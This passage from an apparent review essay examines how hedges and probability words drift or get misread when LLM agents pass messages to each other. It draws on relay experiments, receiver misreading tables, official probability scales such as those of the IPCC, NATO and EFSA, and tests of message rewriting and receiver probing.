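Much longer chains gave a different result. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through 100 copies of Gemini 3.0 Flash in a row. Each copy saw only the previous message and an instruction to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent. They wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and weight, from very tentative to absurdly certain ("mathematical fact"), and ran 100 chains for each. On an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps they all scored around 4.4, with 0.6 points between the highest and the lowest.

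When tentative and confident texts reach a receiver sounding almost the same, no correction can recover the difference between them. A steady rise in certainty would be less of a problem, because a receiver that knew every relay made claims one point more assertive could subtract that point.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In both, tentative texts usually became more certain. The assertive sweetener texts called a finding a "mathematical fact", which few scientists do, so they had more certainty to lose than an ordinary scientific sentence. Belem, Wu and colleagues found that most models weakened between 20 and 50 percent of the scientific findings that started out highly certain, which is partly a pull towards the middle. But Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made about 20 percent of the highly certain findings even more certain, so this pull can't explain all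 the changes.

Ghafouri and Ferrara measured assertiveness only at every tenth step, which leaves out the first few handoffs. Another of their experiments covers those handoffs. It followed 26 details of a news article about library renovations, two of which the researchers classed as hedges. The hedges had a half-life of one step, while the city's name remained in every chain. This is weak evidence about hedges, though, because it rests on two phrases in one article. One was a councilman's view that costs were "likely to increase". The other, that the mayor "acknowledged concerns", hardly marks a claim as uncertain. The article also shrank from 195 words to about 50, so the relays were summarising it and had to leave out some details.

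How much a chain of agents distorts a message depends partly on what the agents are told to do. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated an earlier retelling experiment with 15 agents, and attributed the earlier chains' high accuracy to the instruction to pass on the information "as accurately as possible". In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), agents were also told to reproduce the content faithfully. The strong model's chains showed no drift, but the weak model's did. A wrong name planted in the weak model's chains was still there three steps later in 83 to 100 percent of them, depending on the message format.

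Both studies tracked facts or overall similarity, not hedges. A lost hedge should be at least as hard to repair as a wrong name. A later agent may have enough information to notice that a name is wrong, but it can't tell from "the repair will finish before tonight's backup" that an earlier agent removed the word "probably".

An agent can also remove hedges when it converts text into a structured record. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) describes a system that interviews an author, extracts the content into such a record and uses it to answer readers' questions. The record didn't properly separate what the author stated from inferences and uncertain claims, and the system presented all of it with equal confidence.

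Every chain tested for changes in certainty used copies of one model. A chain of different models might drift more or less, depending on whether their tendencies reinforce or offset each other. The results do show that pairs of agents from the same developer can lose a hedge as they pass messages to each other, as the third answer predicts.

### Five receivers and the same question

Yang and colleagues come closest to measuring misreading across models from different developers. They took 6,629 factual questions from six collections, put each into the same template and sent it to five open models. Each model had to choose the description that best matched the message from three options: the intended task, a different task and "none of these". If a question asked for a particular person or thing, such as the name of a fashion designer, the different task was to give the category the answer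 belonged to. They gave each model every question six times, with different wording and a different order of options.

The table shows the percentage of times each receiver failed to choose the intended task, by the task's position in the list.

| Receiver | All positions | Listed first | Listed second | Listed last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B (Alibaba) | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B (Google) | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
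| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (Mistral) | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron-3 Nano 30B (Nvidia) | 10.7 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 24.5 |

Within each collection, the worst receiver failed about 4 to 13 times as often as the best. But Nemotron's high failure rate comes mostly from its tendency to avoid the last option, whatever that option is. It failed 7.9 percentage points more often than the average of the other four receivers across all positions, and only 0.9 points more often when the intended task was listed first or second. This is mainly a quirk in how Nemotron answers multiple-choice questions, and it would do no harm in an ordinary message.

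The receivers still differ after this correction. With the intended task listed first or second, Mistral's model failed in 5.5 percent of cases, 3.8 times as often as Alibaba's Qwen3.6, which failed in 1.5 percent. The correction also weakens Yang and colleagues' argument that a receiver's risk isn't a single number. They base this partly on the most reliable receiver changing from one collection to another. When cases with the intended task listed last are excluded, Qwen3.6 is the most reliable on all six collections, although the least reliable is still Mistral's model on some and Nemotron on others.

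### Misreading and wrong answers

The receivers also had to answer the questions, in a separate query that didn't show the task descriptions. They failed in 59.5 percent of cases, mostly because they didn't know the answer. In almost 95 percent of these failures, the receiver had chosen the intended task when asked. Misreading therefore seems to cause few of the failures, at least when the message is a short question about a hard fact.

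When a receiver chose the wrong task, it still gave an acceptable answer 32 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues conclude that checking only the answers would miss many misreadings. But some of these receivers probably interpreted the question correctly when they answered it and went wrong only in the multiple-choice test. In the collection with the easiest questions, receivers answered correctly in 72 percent of the cases they had supposedly misread, compared with 76 percent of all cases. A receiver that had misread the question as a request for a category would rarely give the right name.

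The true rate of misreading could therefore be lower than the measured one. It could also be higher, because the test offered only one wrong task for each message, and a receiver might have misunderstood the message in some other way.

None of the messages tested a vague or hedged word. The paper introduces the problem with the instruction to "prioritise urgent cases" and states that its first experiment "confirms that this happens in practice". The experiment shows only that receivers sometimes disagree about whether a question asks for a name or a category. The messages also all came from one template rather than from a model. An agent's handoff is usually longer and leaves more room for misunderstanding, so the failure rates of 2 to 11 percent may be a poor guide to how often agents misread hedged messages.

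### Knowing who will read the message

A sender could allow for a receiver's habits if it could predict them. Yang and colleagues trained a program to estimate, before a message is sent, the chance that a given receiver will misread it. Its AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, was 0.732 for a known receiver and 0.729 without any information about the receiver. A language model that judged only whether the message was ambiguous scored 0.552, so messages that look unclear are not necessarily the ones that receivers misread.

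Information about the receiver helped much more with predicting the level of risk, reducing the average gap between predicted and actual failure rates from 3.2 to 1.0 percentage points. But adjusting the predictions to each receiver's usual failure rate achieved 93 percent of that improvement. Knowing that Nemotron fails often helped much more than knowing which messages Nemotron in particular would misread. The experiment therefore found mostly differences in overall reliability, rather than the distinct patterns of reading that the second answer proposes. The result could be different for hedges, because a receiver that identifies tasks perfectly reliably can still read "likely" as a high number.

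In many systems the sender doesn't know which model will receive its message. Yang and colleagues therefore trained another program to identify the receiver from its earlier replies. With five possible receivers, random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The program was right 22.6 percent of the time after one reply, 24.9 percent after five and 29.0 percent after twenty. It recognised Nemotron 71 percent of the time but almost never named Gemma. Replies to factual questions may be a poor clue, and the experiment didn't include hedged replies. But a sender that has exchanged a few ordinary messages with an unknown model probably can't tell how that model reads "likely".

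### What lists of failures include

*Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) combines work from nine fields into eleven causes of misunderstanding. Eight create a misunderstanding, two make it larger, and the last determines whether anyone notices and corrects it. Abbaschian argues that agents differ most from people in this last step, correction. People stop to clear up a problem about once every 1.4 minutes of conversation.

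One of Abbaschian's invented examples does involve hedges. A minister reads an AI system's summary of an official letter and takes the lack of hedges as a sign of urgency, when the system had left them out of the summary. The retelling experiments make such a loss plausible. The minister understands the remaining words correctly, so agreement on what "likely" means wouldn't have helped.

Abbaschian also cites a study by Cemri and colleagues, in which communication breakdown between agents was one of three main categories of failure. The category is too broad to show how many breakdowns involved a hedge. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) argues that open-ended goals such as "optimize efficiency" are easy to misread, and that the next agent then plans from the mistaken result as if it were correct. This is a plausible way for a vague word to cause errors, but the paper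 doesn't measure how often it happens.

*Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (Zhang, Yue and He, 2026) distinguishes labels with an unclear meaning from cases in which two agents draw different conclusions from the same result. In one of its medical examples, a general triage agent treats a heart rate of 140 beats per minute as an emergency, while an agent specialised in children considers it normal for a newborn. Both agents have the exact figure, but they disagree because they use different cut-offs.

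## What reduces misreading

Replacing words with numbers won't prevent every error, because agents with the same exact figure can still disagree about what to do. The possible remedies fix different faults and have different drawbacks.

| Remedy | What it can fix | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers instead of words | Different readings of a word | Bad estimates and different cut-offs | May look more precise than the evidence allows |
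| A fixed scale of words and ranges | Large differences between readings | Doubt about where in the range the chance lies | Both sides must follow the same scale |
| Rewriting the message | Missing or unclear instructions | The receiver's lack of knowledge | Extra work for a model before each message |
| Testing the receiver first | Wrong guesses about how it reads | Messages that no wording would improve | Extra messages and delay |

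### Numbers instead of words

If the sender writes "75 percent" instead of "likely", neither model has to convert between words and numbers. That removes the round-trip error and the gap between the two models' readings. Numbers also distinguish cases that one word would cover. In the earlier example, where "likely" covered any chance from 65 to 85 percent, accurate numbers would cut the receiver's lowest possible error rate from 25 percent to zero.

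But the numbers a model states may not be accurate. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) calls a model calibrated if, for example, 90 percent of the answers it gives a 90 percent chance are correct. Petridis and colleagues cite a review which found that models' stated confidence is less reliable than the probabilities they compute internally, and more often too high. They also cite a study by Tanneru and colleagues in which stated confidence was nearly always close to the maximum, whether the answer was right or wrong.

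If the sender's numbers in the backup example are all 10 points too high, the receiver runs the backup whenever the true chance is above 70 percent instead of 80. It then makes the wrong decision in half of the cases, twice as many as if it had postponed the backup on every "likely". Words don't protect against overconfidence either, because an overconfident sender may also choose too strong a word. A receiver with a record of the sender's past estimates could subtract the 10 points, but it couldn't correct a sender that writes "95 percent" every time, because that number doesn't separate good answers from bad ones.

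Exact numbers can also suggest false precision. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) gives this as a reason most people avoid them. Dhami and Mandel still recommend precise numbers to senders who want to be clear. A range such as "65 to 85 percent" is a compromise that also shows how firm the estimate is. But if the receiver's cut-off falls inside the range, the receiver needs another rule, such as using the midpoint.

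### Official scales

Several organisations have tied probability words to numerical ranges, as Kent tried to do at the CIA. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares the scales of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and NATO's intelligence doctrine. These are the entries for "likely" and for the stronger term that all three include.

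| Term | EFSA | IPCC | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 66–90% | 66–100% | 60–90% |
| Very likely (NATO: "highly likely") | 90–95% | 90–100% | above 90% |

US intelligence agencies have their own scale, in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets "very unlikely" at 5 to 20 percent.

The scales are similar but not interchangeable. A 62 percent chance is "likely" on NATO's scale but too low on the other two. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so a 95 percent chance is both "likely" and "very likely". Budescu recommends ranges that don't overlap.

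If the message said "likely", none of these scales would settle the backup decision, because the 80 percent cut-off lies inside all three ranges for that word. "Very likely" would settle it under any of them. A developer who knows the cut-off could design a scale with a boundary there, for example by ending "likely" at 80 percent. "Likely" would then settle this decision, but not one with a cut-off of 70 percent.

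### Whether people follow a scale

People often don't follow a scale that assigns number ranges to probability words, even when they have it in front of them. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked people to put numbers on the probability words in IPCC sentences. The answers differed significantly from the official ranges, even among participants who had access to them. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes a slight benefit from making the table of ranges available.

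Printing the numerical range beside a probability word reduces misreading more than giving readers a separate table of ranges. For *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues collected almost 11,000 responses in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read eight IPCC sentences containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". One group had the table, while the other saw the range in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

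In every country studied, people read the IPCC's probability words as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. When the sentence included the numerical range, their readings moved closer to the official meanings, and speakers of different languages agreed more. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where one of the researchers worked, the share of readings that matched the guidelines doubled for the most extreme words.

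Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the US intelligence ranges on 924 people, using formats that included "X is very unlikely (05–20%)". According to Petridis and colleagues' summary, people followed the guidelines less consistently for negative words such as "unlikely". *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, a re-analysis of Wintle's data, also describes a test of the NATO scale on 1,202 people, who understood the intended chance significantly better from a range, with or without a word, than from a word alone. If a range works without the word, two agents have little reason to send the word.

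Another option is to change the ranges to fit how people already use the words. Budescu and his colleagues based a revised scale on Americans' answers, then tested it on British and Australian answers. About 40 percent of the British and Australian answers fell within the revised ranges, compared with 26 percent for the IPCC's. A writer who followed the revised scale would be understood more often, but most readings would still fall outside its ranges.

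### Whether models would follow one

Models might follow a scale better than people do, because a model processes a scale in its prompt along with the message, while a person can ignore one at the back of a report. A search of research preprints found no test of this. In the closest test, by Petridis and colleagues, most models handled the prompt's definitions of 0, 50 and 100 well, though GPT-5.4 nano sometimes reversed them.

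A scale wouldn't remove prior-knowledge bias, however, and it may improve a sender's hedges less than the training that Eikema and colleagues tested.

A developer can have ordinary software apply the scale instead of relying on the model to do it. The sender would give a number for the receiving agent to use, and the software would add the matching word for any person who reads the message.

### Rewriting the message

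Yang and colleagues tested whether better wording reduces interpretation failures. They used 1,579 factual questions and the same five receivers from their main experiment. Each receiver took the multiple-choice test 36 times per message, with every order of the options.

The researchers first measured how eight features of a message affected the risk of misreading, including its length, a missing question mark, and failure to specify the kind of answer expected. DeepSeek V4 Flash then wrote four new versions of each question, with instructions to remove the riskiest features. A separate check rejected versions that changed the task, and a program sent the remaining version with the lowest predicted risk. The table gives average failure rates in percent.

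| Message | Misread | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.16 | 59.33 |
| Rewritten with a general request for clarity | 3.85 | 58.15 |
| General rewrite with the lowest predicted risk | 3.47 | 58.20 |
| Rewritten to remove risky features | 2.31 | 58.33 |
| The same, with the receiver's identity known | 2.30 | 58.58 |
| Rewritten to remove one feature at a time | 2.12 | 58.75 |

Removing risky features cut misreading by 44 percent. Most of the reduction came from adding a line that states the required output, such as "Give the name of the Italian fashion designer." The method kept the question and added such a line in 97 percent of the messages it changed. General rewrites, 95 percent of which did not state the required output, slightly increased misreading for three of the five receivers.

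The improvement may be smaller in practice. In the test, receivers had to identify what kind of answer a question called for, such as a name or a category, and the added line states this directly. Receivers also gave no more correct answers than they did with the general rewrites. More than half of the average reduction in failures came from Nemotron, whose failure rate fell from 8.73 to 3.76 percent. Nemotron tends to avoid the last option on a list, which wouldn't matter in an ordinary message.

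However, the repair used few tokens (pieces of text), about 1,220 per question including the checks. Removing one feature at a time used about twice as many and reduced misreading by only another 0.19 points.

### When it helps to know the receiver

Telling the system which model would receive the message changed the failure rate by only 0.01 points. The theorem mentioned earlier, that knowing the receiver helps only if it can change which message is best, explains why. Let p_j(r) be the chance that receiver r misreads message j. If all messages cost the same to send, the value of knowing the receiver is

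Δ = min_j E[p_j(R)] − E[min_j p_j(R)],

where E is the average over the receivers the sender might have. The first term is the failure rate of the best single message for all of them. The second is the failure rate when the sender can pick the best message for each.

If j₀ is the best single message, Δ is the average of p_{j₀}(r) − min_j p_j(r), which is how much worse j₀ is for receiver r than that receiver's best message. Neither this difference nor Δ can be negative, and Δ is zero only if no other message is better than j₀ for any receiver the sender might have. If j₀ is at least 10 points worse than the best message for at least a fifth of receivers, Δ is at least 0.2 × 10 = 2 points.

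In the rewriting experiment, not stating the output was the riskiest feature of a message for all five receivers, so the same message was nearly always best for all of them. When the system treated the five receivers as equally likely, instead of estimating which one would get the message, only 2 of its 7,895 message choices changed.

### Testing the receiver first

In another experiment by Yang and colleagues, the sender tried to identify an unknown receiver by giving it one stored test question before sending the message. The only feedback was whether the receiver answered correctly, which the sender used to update its estimate of which model it was messaging. It then chose between the original message and up to four general rewrites.

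Without a test question, receivers misread 3.84 percent of messages. Knowing the receiver's identity would have lowered the rate to 3.77 percent, a gap of 0.06 points when calculated from the unrounded rates. With the best method, the sender asked a question only when the answer was likely to change its choice of message. It asked in 20 percent of cases, which lowered the rate to 3.79 percent and closed 78 percent of the gap. Choosing the questions that revealed the most about the receiver's identity closed only 5 percent of the gap, although the sender identified the receiver just as often.

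The benefit is tiny in absolute terms. A version that asked in 18 percent of cases prevented about one misreading for every 400 questions. In a repeat of the experiment with 2,400 new messages, the reduction was no longer statistically significant, and receivers gave slightly fewer correct answers than without the test questions. Yang and colleagues warn that asking by default could flood a large network with queries.

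These test questions were unrelated to the message, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would help to ask a receiver how it interpreted the message, as people do to clear up a misunderstanding.

### What this suggests for vague words

These experiments didn't test vague words either, so applying the results to hedges is an inference. The theorem covers any kind of message, and with hedges the best wording could easily depend on the receiver. Suppose a receiver runs the backup if the repair has at least an 80 percent chance of finishing in time, postpones the backup at 40 to 80 percent, and cancels the repair below 40. The sender's estimate is 60 percent, so the receiver should postpone the backup. Here are two invented receivers.

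| Wording | Receiver 1 | Receiver 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "likely" | reads 85%, runs the backup | reads 65%, postpones it |
| "possible" | reads 55%, postpones it | reads 15%, cancels the repair |
| "60 percent" | postpones it | postpones it |

Each word leads one receiver to the wrong action. If the two receivers are equally common, a sender limited to these words fails half the time when it doesn't know which receiver it has, and never when it does. Knowing the receiver therefore raises the success rate by 50 percentage points. That gain falls to zero if the sender has a number and can write "60 percent", which works for both receivers. Stating the number helps with hedges in the same way that the line stating the output helped with questions.

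Words for degree and urgency may more often have to be clarified differently for different receivers. "Increase it slightly, from 10 to 12 percent" should work with most models, but no number fully replaces "high priority". The sender may have to give one receiver a deadline and tell another what other work the task may displace.

A repair can also harm one receiver while helping the others. In an early version of the rewriting experiment, the added line sometimes contained words such as "kind" or "attribute". Misreading still fell on average, but OpenAI's gpt-oss took those words literally. Its failure rate on questions that asked for a particular attribute was 2.65 points higher than with the original messages.

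### When to stay vague

A sender with no precise estimate shouldn't make one up. Its evidence may not support fine distinctions, as Kent found with intelligence estimates. Under Budescu's proposal for the IPCC, writers would give the standard range for "likely" by default and a narrower one, such as 65 to 75 percent, only when the data justify it. An agent that can't support even the standard range could say it has no estimate, which is clearer than writing "possible".

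Vague wording is also useful when the receiver has more information than the sender. If the maintenance program hasn't read the tables, asking for "a slight change" lets an agent that has read them choose the size of the change. An exact figure could force that agent to make the wrong change. The sender can still reduce the risk of misreading by stating the purpose, for example that the new dates must fit in the column.

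*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* notes that people may prefer probability words for strategic reasons. One possible motive is that it's hard to prove a "possible" wrong. That is a disadvantage in a system of agents, because a developer can't find out which agent is overconfident unless the agents give estimates that can turn out to be wrong.
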